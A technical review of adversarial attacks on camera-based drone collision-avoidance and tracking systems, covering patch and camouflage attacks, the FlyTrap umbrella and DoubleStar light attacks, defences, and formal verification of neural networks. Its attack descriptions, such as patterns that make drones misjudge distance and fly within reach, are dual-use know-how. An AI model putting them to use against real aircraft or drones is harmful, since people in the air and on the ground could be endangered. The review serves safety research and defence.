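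Camouflage that lowers contrast requires no fine detail. If an aircraft's surface is about as bright as the background, the whole 14-pixel shape becomes faint. AirTrack already misses more aircraft against the ground than against the sky, even when no one has tried to hide them. Hartnett and colleagues argue that an adversarial pattern is a realistic threat only if no easier method works as well, and plain camouflage may often be that easier method. However, an aircraft that blends into a pale sky may stand out against dark woodland.

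A larger pattern could keep more detail. At 700 m, a surface 10 m wide spans about 33 pixels. However, most of an aeroplane's large surfaces are the tops and bottoms of its wings, which are nearly edge-on to a camera directly ahead at the same height. In the roof-pattern simulation, the success rate fell from 29% when the camera was within 10° of directly overhead to zero beyond 60°. An intruder that is banking, climbing or crossing from the side shows more of its surface, so results from head-on views wouldn't cover every encounter.

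### Why altered image data escapes this limit

An attacker who changes the image after the camera has recorded it doesn't have to fit the pattern onto the aircraft or allow for printing, viewing angle or blur. The attacker can change any pixel in the frame, and can alter empty sky as easily as the aircraft.

The altered images remained effective at greater range in the TNO study. They reduced mAP from 0.86 to 0.09 at 1 km and from 0.40 to 0.01 at 4 km. At 4.5 km it fell from 0.10 to zero, but the detector was nearly useless there even without the attack. An attacker with enough computing power on board might also calculate a new change for each frame, which was far more effective than a fixed pattern in the 24-image experiment.

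These results may not carry over directly to AirTrack or ViSafe, which compare two successive frames. The TNO pattern targeted a detector that processes single images, and van Lier and colleagues say its effect on detectors that also use temporal information is unknown. Frame alignment would shift one copy of a fixed pattern relative to the other, which could weaken the pattern's effect. An attacker who knew about the alignment could account for it, so alignment is not a dependable defence.

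Image changes can also create false detections that trigger unneeded manoeuvres. In that case the attacker doesn't need an aircraft nearby at all.

### Defences and their weaknesses

Adversarial training adds attacked images, with the correct labels, to the training data. Woo and Lee recommend including patterns where an attacker could physically put them. The network becomes more resistant to similar attacks but may still fail against new ones. Hartnett and colleagues think this generally puts the defender at a disadvantage. Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on ordinary images, which would be a serious problem for detectors that already miss many aircraft below the horizon.

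Another approach is to find the patch and remove it before detection. Woo and Lee cite later research showing that locating the patch accurately doesn't always restore detection. At long range, where an aircraft might span 14 pixels in each direction and the patch three, there would be little to locate, and removing the patch would also remove part of the aircraft's image. Woo and Lee also suggest combining several detectors, but the transfer results from Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas and from Quaranta show that one pattern can mislead several related networks.

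Certified patch defences rely on a proof of robustness rather than on test results. One design divides an image into overlapping strips, classifies each strip separately and takes a vote. A small patch touches only some strips, so it can change only a limited number of votes.

Suppose a crop 20 pixels wide contains an aircraft 14 pixels wide. The software moves a 4-pixel strip across the crop one pixel at a time, wrapping around at the edge, which gives 20 strips. The aircraft appears in 17 of them. A patch 3 pixels wide touches 6 strips, so even if it changes all six votes, "aircraft" still wins 11 to 9. A patch 5 pixels wide touches 8 strips and could reverse the result.

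This example is optimistic because it assumes that the classifier can recognize an aircraft from a strip containing only one column of it. The proof also covers only patches up to the stated size, not attacks that change the whole image. Proofs of local robustness instead cover small changes to every pixel. In a system like AirTrack, the vote never takes place if the attack hides the aircraft from the detector that proposes the crops.

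Checks over time can catch an attack that works only some of the time. A tracker can continue an aircraft's path through a few missed frames, and software can flag an object that repeatedly appears and disappears. But if a pattern hides the intruder from the start, the tracker has no path to continue and the software has nothing inconsistent to flag. An attack can also target the tracker itself, as FlyTrap does on drones that follow people.

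Encryption and authentication can make it harder to alter images between the camera and the computer, but they don't help if the camera is compromised or the pattern is in the scene. The TNO researchers note that their pattern adds fine detail that normal camera optics might not produce, so software could look for that detail in the image's frequency spectrum or check whether the compressed file is unusually large. An attacker who knew about these checks could try to design a smoother pattern.

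Cross-checks with other sensors are stronger because a pattern that misleads a camera network has no direct effect on radar or radio signals. Only radar can detect non-cooperative intruders, though, and ADS-B messages can be faked because they carry no authentication. In the Canadian trial, the EchoFlight radar missed about 20% of intruders, and the camera missed 3.4% of those above the horizon. If these misses were independent, both sensors would miss about 0.7% of intruders above the horizon. If an attack blinded the camera completely, that figure would rise to about 20%.

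That calculation assumes the drone acts when either sensor detects an aircraft. Because the radar also reported many false tracks, a designer might require the camera to confirm each track before the drone manoeuvres. With that rule, an attack that blinds the camera would stop the drone from acting on correct radar detections.

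## Misleading a drone's tracking and distance estimates: the FlyTrap experiments

An attack can also leave an object in full view and make a drone misjudge how far away it is. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) did this to camera drones that follow a person. When the person opened an umbrella with a printed pattern, the drones flew closer, sometimes close enough for the person to hit them. UC Irvine (2026), the researchers' university, notes that a criminal could use such an umbrella against a police drone, or a stalking victim could use it against a drone following them.

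These drones pursue their target instead of avoiding it. The experiments are still relevant to detect and avoid because they trace an error in the image through to the drone's movement, whereas most studies of adversarial patches measure only the detector's score.

### From the size of a box to a distance

The user selects the person on the controller's screen, and the software stores that part of the picture as a template. In each later frame, a network called a single-object tracker searches around the person's last position for the best match to the template. It outputs a box and a confidence value. Unlike ViSafe's tracker, it follows only the object the user selected.

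The drone turns to keep the box in the centre of the picture and flies forwards or backwards to keep it the same size. An object's apparent size is inversely proportional to its distance, so a constant box size should mean a constant distance.

Suppose the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels and the drone is following a person 1.7 m tall from 12 m away. The person is 142 pixels tall in the image. If the tracker draws a box only 71 pixels high, the person appears to be 24 m away, and the drone flies forward to make the box 142 pixels high again. If the box always covers half the person's height, the drone stops 6 m from the person. If the box keeps shrinking relative to the person, the drone continues to approach.

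Xie and colleagues calculate the final distance as $\lambda r d_0$, where $d_0$ is the starting distance, $\lambda$ is the ratio of the umbrella's size to the person's, and $r$ is the ratio of the box's size to the umbrella's. The formula is correct for lengths, but the study measures $r$ as a ratio of areas. They say a ratio of 0.5 halves the distance, which overstates the attack's effect. Halving a box's area reduces its height by only 29%, so if the umbrella and the person are the same size, the drone stops at 71% of its original distance. This error doesn't affect the physical tests, which measured distance directly.

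### Results on recorded video

The researchers attacked four trackers whose design and weights they knew. Three were versions of SiamRPN, which uses a convolutional network to compare the template with the search area, and the fourth was MixFormer, a newer transformer-based tracker. They designed the patterns using drone videos of two people in two places, then digitally inserted the patterns into new videos.

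A frame counts as a success if the box lies entirely within the umbrella, covers less than a set share of its area, and has a confidence above a set threshold. The score averages the success rate over values from 0.1 to 0.9 for both the area and confidence limits. This measure is demanding, since a pattern that always shrank the box to just under half the umbrella's area would score only 56%, even if the box always had full confidence.

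For comparison, the researchers also tried an umbrella showing a photograph of the person. They designed the "progressive" patterns in the table to keep shrinking the box as the drone approaches.

| Tracker | Photograph | Ordinary pattern | Progressive pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | 46.3% | 42.0% | 78.7% |
| SiamRPN, AlexNet version | 37.2% | 17.0% | 35.6% |
| SiamRPN, ResNet version | 24.9% | 44.3% | 50.8% |
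| SiamRPN, MobileNet version | 35.5% | 32.1% | 49.1% |
| Average | 36.0% | 33.9% | 53.6% |

On average, the ordinary pattern was no better than a photograph. The progressive pattern was better against three trackers but slightly worse against the AlexNet version, although Xie and colleagues describe its advantage as consistent.

The progressive patterns' advantage over the photographs was clearer with new people and places. When both the person and the place were new, the patterns scored 34.0% and the photographs 12.6%. When only the place was new, the patterns scored 61.8%, higher than in the places they were designed for. The test used only six videos, so those scenes may have been easier.

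The patterns transferred poorly between trackers. Against trackers they were not designed for, ordinary patterns averaged 13.1% and progressive ones 4.0%. The ordinary pattern for MixFormer transferred best, at 18.2%. It looks roughly like a standing person, which may be why other trackers also responded to it.

### Printed umbrellas and commercial drones

Xie and colleagues then had the patterns printed on umbrellas and filmed them with a phone. The umbrellas worked well at 20 m, about the maximum distance at which consumer drones usually follow a person, and some still had an effect at 30 to 40 m. In a digital test, the patterns still worked when aimed about 10° off, but were much weaker at 30°.

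The next test was closed-loop, meaning that each movement of the drone changed what its camera saw next. The researchers built their own tracking drone, but in this test an experimenter carried it by hand towards the umbrella until the box returned to its original size. They did this from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 m for each tracker and umbrella.

Every trial ended within 9 m, the assumed reach of a net gun, but this 100% success rate includes some trials that started within 9 m. The results at 0.5 m are more informative. The two progressive umbrellas, one for MixFormer and one for the ResNet version of SiamRPN, brought the drone that close in all their trials, while the ordinary umbrellas never did. Because the drone was carried, the trials did not account for its flight dynamics or any obstacle sensors that might have stopped it.

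The tests on commercial drones did use real flights. The researchers had no access to these drones' software, and flew each model ten times.

| Drone | Starting distance | Ended within 9 m | Ended within 6 m | Ended within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 8 of 10 |

Xie and colleagues count an approach within 0.5 m as a crash, because the person can then hit the drone with the umbrella. The Neo and the HoverAir had to misjudge the distance by only 1.5 m to come that close. The researchers suspect that the Mini 4 Pro checks its tracking in ways that the two lighter drones don't. The HoverAir X1 has no obstacle sensors to check its camera's estimates against (DroneXL, 2026). Ten flights are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The attack succeeded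 in six of ten flights against the Mini 4 Pro, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 88% for the true rate.

The only umbrella that worked on the commercial drones had the ordinary MixFormer pattern, which resembles a person. These results did not come from the progressive design, which had brought the researchers' own drone within 0.5 m. The pattern itself seems to have caused the approach, because none of the drones reacted to a plain black umbrella in ten repeated tests, and another patterned umbrella with similar brightness also failed. In one flight, the Mini 4 Pro's screen showed the box shrinking onto a small part of the umbrella as the drone flew forward at 5 m/s and descended at 2.5 m/s.

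UC Irvine says the attack can work in various weather and lighting conditions. The published results compare trackers, people, places, distances and angles, but not weather, so they don't measure how much rain or low light would weaken the attack.

### Consistency checks and the makers' responses

The researchers tested three defences that look for inconsistencies over time or between networks. PercepGuard checks whether the tracker's box changes shape and moves as a pedestrian's would. It raised an alarm on 60.7% of the original attacks but on only 2.8% of those redesigned to evade it. VOGUES compares the tracker's box with the output of a separate object detector and checks the person's pose. Redesigning the attack reduced its alarm rate from 88.8% to 52.4%. A plain umbrella caused alarms 66.3% of the time, so a drone that responded to every alarm would often stop following people carrying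 ordinary umbrellas.

A detect-and-avoid system might be able to use a stricter version of the VOGUES check, since it wouldn't need to allow for people opening umbrellas. But a second detector can also miss a distant aircraft, and the system would then have to decide which network to trust.

VisionGuard, the third defence, looks for unexpected changes in the drone's own motion. In a test with one simulated attack and one normal flight, it failed at every alarm threshold the researchers tried, including some at which normal tracking set off the alarm. The attack is difficult for this method to catch because a drone that accelerates smoothly towards the person it is tracking moves much as it would if that person really were walking away.

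DroneXL suggests requiring satellite positioning, inertial sensors or depth sensors to confirm what the camera shows. The first two measure only the drone's own motion. They could show that a person would have to be running at 5 m/s to match the camera image, but if the person appeared to be retreating slowly, they could not show that the person was standing still. A depth sensor could expose the error directly because it measures the distance to the umbrella.

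Xie and colleagues told both manufacturers about the weakness before publishing. According to *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026), DJI confirmed receiving the findings but declined to comment on the uses described, saying its products are not for military purposes. The article gives no response from HoverAir and mentions no fix from either company. DroneXL doubts that a software patch would be enough, because the drones are working as designed when they approach.

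### DoubleStar and attacks on depth

An earlier attack had the opposite effect, making drones retreat from obstacles that weren't there. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *DoubleStar*, shone bright light at the stereo cameras that many drones use to avoid obstacles. A stereo system finds the same point in its left and right images and calculates the distance as

$$z = \frac{fb}{q}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $b$ is the distance between the two cameras and $q$ is the disparity, the difference between the point's positions in the two images. If $f$ is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 12 cm apart, an object 6 m away has a disparity of 20 pixels. If the software wrongly matches two bright spots that are 240 pixels apart, it calculates an obstacle at 0.5 m. The spots can be the light itself or lens flare, which is light reflected inside the lens.

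Zhou and colleagues deceived two commercial stereo cameras and a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2 without access to their software. Their headline ranges are 15 m at night and 8 m by day, but these include false distances too large to make the drone react. Counting only those below 6 m, which trigger its obstacle avoidance, they give ranges of 13 m and 7 m. (Their own results also include some such readings at 8 m by day.)

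In flight, the Phantom stopped in front of the false obstacle while the pilot was still commanding it to move forward. In a mode that steers around obstacles, it drifted off course. The attack also worked in snow, rain and a 20 mph wind, with the drone flying at 1 m/s and 2 to 3 m above the ground. It could fail in strong ambient light, at higher speed or at greater height. The limit for ambient light was about 4,000 lux, and full daylight is usually well above 10,000, so the attack is better suited to night or a dull day.

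FlyTrap needs no light source, and its pattern works outdoors in daylight. Xie and colleagues also present FlyTrap and DoubleStar as complementary, because a FlyTrap umbrella could draw a drone within DoubleStar's range.

Other research since DoubleStar has attacked cars that estimate distance with one camera. Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, designed camouflage that covers a whole vehicle, because flat patches lose much of their effect when the angle or distance changes. DoubleStar's lead researcher later used lenses to disturb single-camera distance estimates in *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation* (Zhou and colleagues, 2024). An aircraft detector that judges distance from one view is more like these systems than like a stereo camera.

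Stereo cameras are of little use at the ranges aircraft need. With ViSafe's focal length of 2,285 pixels and cameras 12 cm apart, an intruder 700 m away has a disparity of only 0.4 pixels. Placing the cameras 2 m apart would raise the disparity to 6.5 pixels, so a larger drone might be able to use stereo. An attacker would then have to deceive the system from hundreds of metres away instead of 15 metres.

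### What could happen to a system that avoids aircraft

Neither FlyTrap nor DoubleStar tested a drone that avoids other aircraft, so any effect on detect and avoid is an inference. The most direct effect would be a late manoeuvre. For example, the avoidance logic might act when an intruder appears to be 1,000 m away. If the bounding box covers only half the intruder's width, the system estimates twice the true distance and acts at 500 m. At a closing speed of 85 m/s, that leaves 5.9 seconds instead of 11.8.

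Logic that also uses closing speed may be less vulnerable to a constant error of this kind. If every box is half the correct width, the estimated distance and closing speed both double, but the time to collision stays the same. AirTrack's estimate of the time to closest approach depends only on how fast the box grows, so it wouldn't change either.

ViSafe's controller would respond more strongly if its estimates of distance and closing speed both doubled. For an intruder 287 m away and closing at 20 m/s, its barrier function is about 1.0, and any value above zero is unsafe. Doubling both estimates raises the value to 3.7. But if only the distance estimate doubled, to 574 m, and the closing speed was correct, the value would be −0.3 and the controller would treat the situation as safe.

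Box size alone would produce that second error only if the box covered half the intruder's width at 287 m and a third at 143 m. The box would have to keep shrinking relative to the aircraft, as it did with the progressive umbrellas. Those umbrellas worked at close range on trackers the researchers knew, but none worked on a commercial drone. ViSafe's network also estimates distance separately from box size, so an attack that changed the box might leave the distance correct.

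Such an attack is much harder at long range. A pattern would have to be 35 m wide, about the wingspan of a Boeing 737, to cover as many pixels at 700 m as a 1 m umbrella does at 20 m. As with patches that hide an aircraft, a pattern that works only at close range would have time to affect the outcome only in a slow encounter.

The viewing angle could help either the attacker or the detect-and-avoid system. An intruder can't easily turn a painted surface towards the ownship the way a person can aim an umbrella at a drone. However, if both aircraft fly straight at constant speed on a collision course, the intruder keeps the same side towards the camera. Once the ownship turns away, the distance and angle change in ways that would probably weaken the pattern's effect. A drone following its target instead moves closer with each error, which makes the pattern clearer.

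An avoidance system's detector also searches for aircraft anew in every frame instead of relying on a template chosen at the start, so it has repeated chances to find the whole intruder. If one correct detection is enough to raise an alert, the attack has to work in almost every frame.

This sensitivity also makes a needless manoeuvre easier to cause, because a single false detection or an oversized box could be enough. DoubleStar showed that a real drone would override its pilot in response to a false obstacle. Lens flare from the sun might cause a similar false detection without an attacker, although neither study tested this on an aircraft detector.

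Requiring several consistent detections would reject brief false alarms with only a short delay. At eight images a second, five successive detections take half a second, during which aircraft closing at 85 m/s get about 43 m nearer. The delay grows if the detector misses the intruder in some frames, and a steady false image would still be accepted. Checking against a radar range, if available, would be a stronger safeguard.

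A track could also switch to the wrong object. If a false detection appears where the tracker predicts the intruder will be, the tracker may add it to the existing track and calculate the wrong position and speed. In one of Xie and colleagues' test videos, the tracker stayed on the umbrella even when another person walked close by. A system that tracks several aircraft could start a new track for the real intruder, with the same delay as after a lost track.

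Researchers could measure the effect of these distance errors without designing an attack. In ViSafe's simulator, they could give the controller distances that are wrong by a constant factor, then by a factor that grows as the intruder approaches, and count how often the aircraft come too close.

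## Proving bounds on neural networks: from avoidance logic to image detectors

Feeding a simulator wrong distances would show how often the avoidance logic fails, but only in the encounters simulated. Formal verification tries to prove that a system behaves acceptably for every input in a stated set. Researchers have done this for networks that choose a manoeuvre from a few numbers, but have made much less progress with networks that find objects in images.

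### A network in place of a lookup table

ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for small drones, chooses manoeuvres using a large table of scores, which may need more memory than a small drone's computer has. Irfan, Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the horizontal part of an early prototype's table, then tried to prove the networks safe (*Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, 2020).

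The table covers 121 million situations. Seven values define each one: the intruder's range, bearing and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous instruction. For each situation, the table lists a score for each of five instructions: "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right at 1.5° per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3° per second. The system chooses the instruction with the lowest score.

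The researchers trained 50 small networks, one for each combination of previous instruction and time to loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the remaining five values as input and has five hidden layers of 30 neurons. Together the networks occupy 792 kB, compared with about 2 GB for the table, and they match the table's instruction in 94.4% of situations. Verification has to check whether the networks give dangerous instructions in the other 5.6%, or in situations that fall between the table's entries.

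### Checking the instructions one region at a time

A network $N$ is locally robust at an input $x$ if, for every $x'$,

$$\|x' - x\| \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \text{label}(N, x') = \text{label}(N, x)$$

The label here is the instruction with the lowest score. A small change in the intruder's position should not switch the instruction from "clear of conflict" to a strong left turn.

This can't hold everywhere, because the instruction has to change somewhere. Checking each training point separately would also be slow, since each network has more than 810,000 of them. Irfan and colleagues therefore grouped neighbouring points with the same instruction into boxes, each defined by a range for each of the five inputs. They checked whether the network gives that instruction throughout the box. Most boundaries between instructions fall in the gaps between boxes, which they left unchecked.

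For each box, a verification program called Marabou searched for an input at which another instruction scored at least as well. If it found one, the researchers cut the box into four and tried again, stopping when a piece spanned 5% of each input's full range. They then calculated how much of the original box's volume they had proved robust.

They sampled 36,375 boxes, about 1% of the total, from 45 of the networks. The other five can be replaced by a constant "clear of conflict". The median network was robust over 99.66% of the volume, and 41 networks exceeded 95%, but one reached only 67%. Every network had some counterexamples. Checking a box took a median of 3 seconds and a mean of 14 on four processor threads, though 98 boxes needed longer runs or more processors. At 14 seconds each, checking all roughly 3.4 million boxes would take one such machine about a year and a half.

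### Following the encounter second by second

A wrong instruction may do no harm if the next one corrects it, so Irfan and colleagues also examined whole encounters. They used reachability analysis, which calculates every state a system can get into.

The analysis divided the intruder's possible positions and headings into cells. For each cell, a program called ReluVal found every instruction the network might give anywhere inside it. The equations of motion then gave every cell the intruder could occupy one second later. Repeating this process produces a set containing every state the aircraft can reach, along with some they can't, because the calculation rounds outwards to whole cells. If the set never includes an NMAC, no encounter covered by the analysis can end in one.

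With 6.9 million cells, the analysis was inconclusive because the rounding was too coarse. With 34.6 million cells, it proved that the aircraft are at least 1,000 ft apart horizontally, twice the NMAC limit, when they lose vertical separation. ReluVal needed about four hours per network.

That result assumes that the ownship flies at 186 ft/s and the intruder at 142 ft/s, that the intruder never turns, and that the ownship turns at exactly the ordered rate. The researchers then allowed both aircraft's turn rates to vary slightly.

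| Allowed error in turn rate | Proved separation, networks | Proved separation, original table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 ft | 781 ft |
| 0.1° per second | 819 ft | 410 ft |
| 0.2° per second | 475 ft | 280 ft |

With an error of 0.2° per second, separation in the analysis falls below the 500 ft limit, although the networks may still be safe because the dangerous cells may come from rounding. An intruder making even a gentle turn of 1.5° per second is well outside the proof. When every intruder started at maximum range and at the ownship's height, the networks kept 820 ft of separation even with an error of 0.5° per second.

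The published turn rates are also inconsistent. The description of the instructions gives 3° per second for a strong turn, but the proof's model uses 3.5° per second. Unless the second figure is a misprint, the proof assumes a faster turn than the system orders.

A camera-based system would violate a more basic assumption of the proof, that the networks receive an intruder's exact position from the start of the encounter. In the proof, intruders at the ownship's height start at the edge of the table's range, about 11 km away. An intruder first detected at 1.1 km, the average in the Canadian trial, has already crossed the 10 km in which the ownship can turn away in the proof.

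### Why five inputs are manageable

The hidden neurons in these networks use $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. A neuron is off, and outputs zero, when $z$ is negative. It is on, and outputs $z$ unchanged, when $z$ is positive. For a fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs, which is easy to bound, but 150 hidden neurons can have up to $2^{150}$ patterns. *ROSAR* (2024), a study of object detection in sonar images, notes that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids very long running times in the worst case.

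Verification is easier over small input regions, because most neurons stay on or stay off throughout the region. A verifier can cover the whole input space of a five-input network with small regions, because ten intervals per input give only 100,000 boxes. For one ViSafe frame, splitting each pixel's range just once, into a dark half and a bright half, would give a number of boxes about 377,000 digits long.

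The avoidance networks also have a complete specification, because the table gives an answer for every situation. Nobody can list every image that contains an aircraft, so researchers who verify image networks start from one labelled image and consider only small changes to it.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to bound a network's output is to pass intervals through it one layer at a time. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) credits this method, interval bound propagation, to Gowal and colleagues (2018) and notes that it takes only about as much computation as running the network twice.

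Suppose each input lies within $r$ of a centre $c$, where both are lists with one entry per input. A layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$ turns these into

$$\text{new centre} = Wc + b, \qquad \text{new radius} = |W|\,r$$

The radius uses the absolute values of the weights because an uncertain input widens the resulting interval whether its weight is positive or negative. The activation function then acts on both ends of each interval.

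If input $x_1$ lies between 2 and 4 and $x_2$ between 1 and 3, the centres are $c = (3, 2)$ and the radii are $r = (1, 1)$. One neuron calculates $x_1 - x_2$ and another $x_1 + x_2$, with no offsets. The new centres are 1 and 5, and both radii are 2, giving the intervals [−1, 3] and [3, 7]. ReLU raises the negative end to zero, which leaves [0, 3] and [3, 7]. If the next layer adds the two neurons, its output lies in [3, 10].

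The true range is [4, 8]. Reaching 10 would require $x_2 = 1$ in the neuron for $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 = 3$ in the neuron for $x_1 + x_2$. Interval propagation allows this because it does not track that both neurons depend on the same input. Each further layer treats the widened intervals as independent and widens them again. In this example, two layers make the interval 1.75 times as wide as the true range. If every further pair of layers did the same, ten pairs would make it about 270 times as wide.

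Methods such as CROWN keep a formula in terms of the inputs instead. For $z$ between −1 and 3, ReLU lies between the lines $z$ and $0.75(z + 1)$. Replacing the neuron with these lines bounds the output between $2x_1$ and $1.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.75$, which gives the interval [4, 8.5]. A verifier can then split the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off, and recover the exact upper limit of 8. This technique, called branch and bound, works well on small networks, but each split neuron can double the number of cases.

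### Bounding a box instead of an instruction

A detector's output is harder to specify because it includes a box, and a small shift in the box usually doesn't matter. The standard measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that don't overlap.

In *Verification for Object Detection* (2024), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA developed IBP IoU, a method that proves a minimum overlap between the predicted and true boxes. An existing verifier first gives an interval for each of the predicted box's four coordinates. IBP IoU then finds the smallest overlap among all the boxes those intervals allow. Moving an edge away from its true position always lowers the overlap, so the worst box has every edge at one end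 of its interval, and checking these extreme boxes gives the exact minimum.

Small objects suffer most. Suppose the predicted box is correct in the original image, and the verifier proves that no edge can move by more than 2 pixels. The worst case is a box that shrinks on all four sides. For a square box with sides of $L$ pixels, the guaranteed overlap is

$$\left(\frac{L - 4}{L}\right)^2$$

The guaranteed value is 0.92 for a 100-pixel box and 0.51 for a 14-pixel one, the size of AirTrack's helicopter at 700 m. If the edges could move 3 pixels, the value for the smaller box would fall to 0.33.

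Even an overlap of 0.51 leaves a large distance error. Software that calculates distance from box width would place the helicopter 980 m away if the box shrank from 14 to 10 pixels, and 544 m away if it grew to 18. Developers of detect-and-avoid systems would probably do better to prove limits on range and bearing directly.

The calculation also has to consider the intersection and union together. *COMMIT* (2024), a method for systems that combine several sensors, bounds the overlap of three-dimensional boxes by dividing a lower bound on the intersection by an upper bound on the union. In the 14-pixel example, this approach would use the intersection from the smallest box and the union from the largest. It would guarantee an overlap of only 100/324, or 0.31. This bound is valid but much looser, because no single box produces both extremes.

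### What the runway proofs achieved

Cohen and colleagues tested their method on 40 synthetic images of the runway at Reykjavík's domestic airport, seen in clear weather from 0.6 to 2 km away. They reduced the images to 256 by 256 pixels. The runway covered 70 to 706 pixels, presumably by area, so in some images it was about as small as a distant aircraft. The published layer sizes imply a network with about 17 million parameters, more than the AVOIDDS detector has, but only six layers.

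The table shows the share of boxes that the researchers proved would keep an overlap of at least 0.5, using CROWN and the exact overlap calculation. The size of each change is in brackets.

| Type of change | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel independently | 97.2% (0.0004) | 75.0% (0.0006) | 27.8% (0.0008) |
| Brightness of whole image | 94.4% (0.004) | 86.1% (0.006) | 66.7% (0.008) |
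| Contrast of whole image | 82.5% (0.01) | 58.8% (0.02) | 38.1% (0.03) |

The share of boxes proved stable depended heavily on the method. For pixel changes of 0.0004, bounding the parts of the overlap separately reduced this share from 97.2% to 25.0%. Plain interval propagation through the network proved no boxes stable. These figures are minimums, because a box without a proof may still be stable.

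The permitted changes are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.0008 is a fifth of one step on a camera with 256 brightness levels. The TNO attack on vehicle detectors used changes nearly 40 times as large. Bounds are easier to prove for changes to the whole image's brightness, because one number describes them, but 0.008 is only two brightness levels.

In one simulated approach, the guarantee was weakest when the aircraft was farthest from the runway, which is consistent with the box arithmetic. Cohen and colleagues suggest training the network to make it easier to verify, or adding a separate safety check. They also note that a landing system needs a second network to locate the runway's corners. Proofs for one such network held on every test only for pixel changes up to $10^{-8}$, so the researchers give the two networks together the same limit, even though the box detector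 alone reached $2 \times 10^{-4}$. A proof for AirTrack would have to cover a longer chain, with frame alignment, two detection passes and a classifier.

The runway problem further assumes that the network always outputs one box, so it can misplace the runway but can't fail to report it. Detect and avoid is different because an aircraft detector can report nothing, which is its most dangerous error.

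### How far verifiers had got by 2026

An annual competition in neural network verification includes a task closer to this error. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a cut-down YOLOv2 detector for 52-by-52-pixel images. A verifier succeeds if it proves that, after any permitted change, at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence.

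The same task returned a year later, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 66 of its 72 cases. The tool combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. The organizers gave every tool the same time limits and a choice of machines of equal cost. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six tasks; the remaining cases are those it didn't settle.

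| Task | Number of inputs | Permitted change | Proved | Disproved | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu avoidance networks | 5 | Stated ranges of encounters | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Small YOLO detector | 8,112 | Size not given | 66 | 0 | 72 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 150,528 | From one pixel to all pixels | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Indoor object classifiers | 5,376 | Camera moves, such as 0.01 mm or 0.00025° | 93 | 6 | 100 |
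| Classifiers trained to be verifiable | 3,072 or more | 1/255 to 8/255 per pixel | 27 | 11 | 60 |
| Collins Aerospace network | 1.2 million | Size not given | 0 | 6 | 6 |

ACAS Xu is related to ACAS sXu but is designed for larger drones. Software for checking its neural networks has improved much since the original checks, which took from seconds to days and sometimes never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 cases with a limit of about two minutes per case.

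Size alone doesn't prevent a proof, since the tools proved properties of VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, the most of any network in the competition. But the VGG16 cases concern which label the network gives to a whole image, and in some, only one pixel changes. The Collins Aerospace network has about as many inputs as one ViSafe frame has pixels. The tools found counterexamples rather than proofs in all six of its cases, which may be because the network is fragile or because the cases made failures easy to find.

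Robustness proofs exist for changes as large as those in the TNO attack, but only for very small images. For changes of 8/255 (about 3% of the brightness range), the better of two networks for 32-by-32-pixel images provably kept the correct label on 35% of test images. Its accuracy on unaltered images was only 57%, compared with 84% for a similar network trained for changes of 2/255.

*LipSSD* (2026) concludes that formal verification cannot yet be applied to large detection models. The YOLO result is consistent with this, because one ViSafe frame has more than 460 times as many pixels as each of that detector's images.

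*LipSSD* also describes median smoothing, which works with larger detectors. This method runs the detector on many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and takes the median of each box coordinate. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and an attacker's change has total size $\varepsilon$ (the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes), the median stays between two percentiles of the results for the unattacked image. When $\varepsilon = \sigma$, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles.

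An 11-pixel patch that changes each pixel by half the brightness range has a total size of 1.7. Protecting against it with a noise level of $\sigma = 1.7$ would obscure the image, while a much smaller $\sigma$ would give percentiles too extreme to be useful. Processing many copies of every frame would also be hard for a drone's computer at eight frames a second.

These guarantees also depend on the verification software being correct. In the competition's main track, eight of the 13 tools at least once gave an incorrect result or reported a counterexample without supplying it. α,β-CROWN did so once. Vibecheck, which came second and was written mainly with an AI coding assistant, never did. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports faults in the design and code of earlier certifiers and presents one that is itself formally verified. Many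 verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but an aircraft's computer rounds its results, so a case very close to the limit could come out differently in flight.

### Failures outside the permitted changes

A proof of local robustness applies only to the image changes in its stated set. Fog is far outside the sets that researchers have used for runway images. By the usual definition of visibility, an aircraft at a quarter of the visible range has lost about half its contrast, while the largest contrast change in the runway table is 0.03. Fog also affects distant objects more than near ones, so even a larger uniform change in contrast would model it poorly.

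Each proof covers a particular image and changes to it up to a set limit. A picture of an aircraft type that appears in none of the verified images will usually differ from them by far more than that limit, so no proof will cover it.

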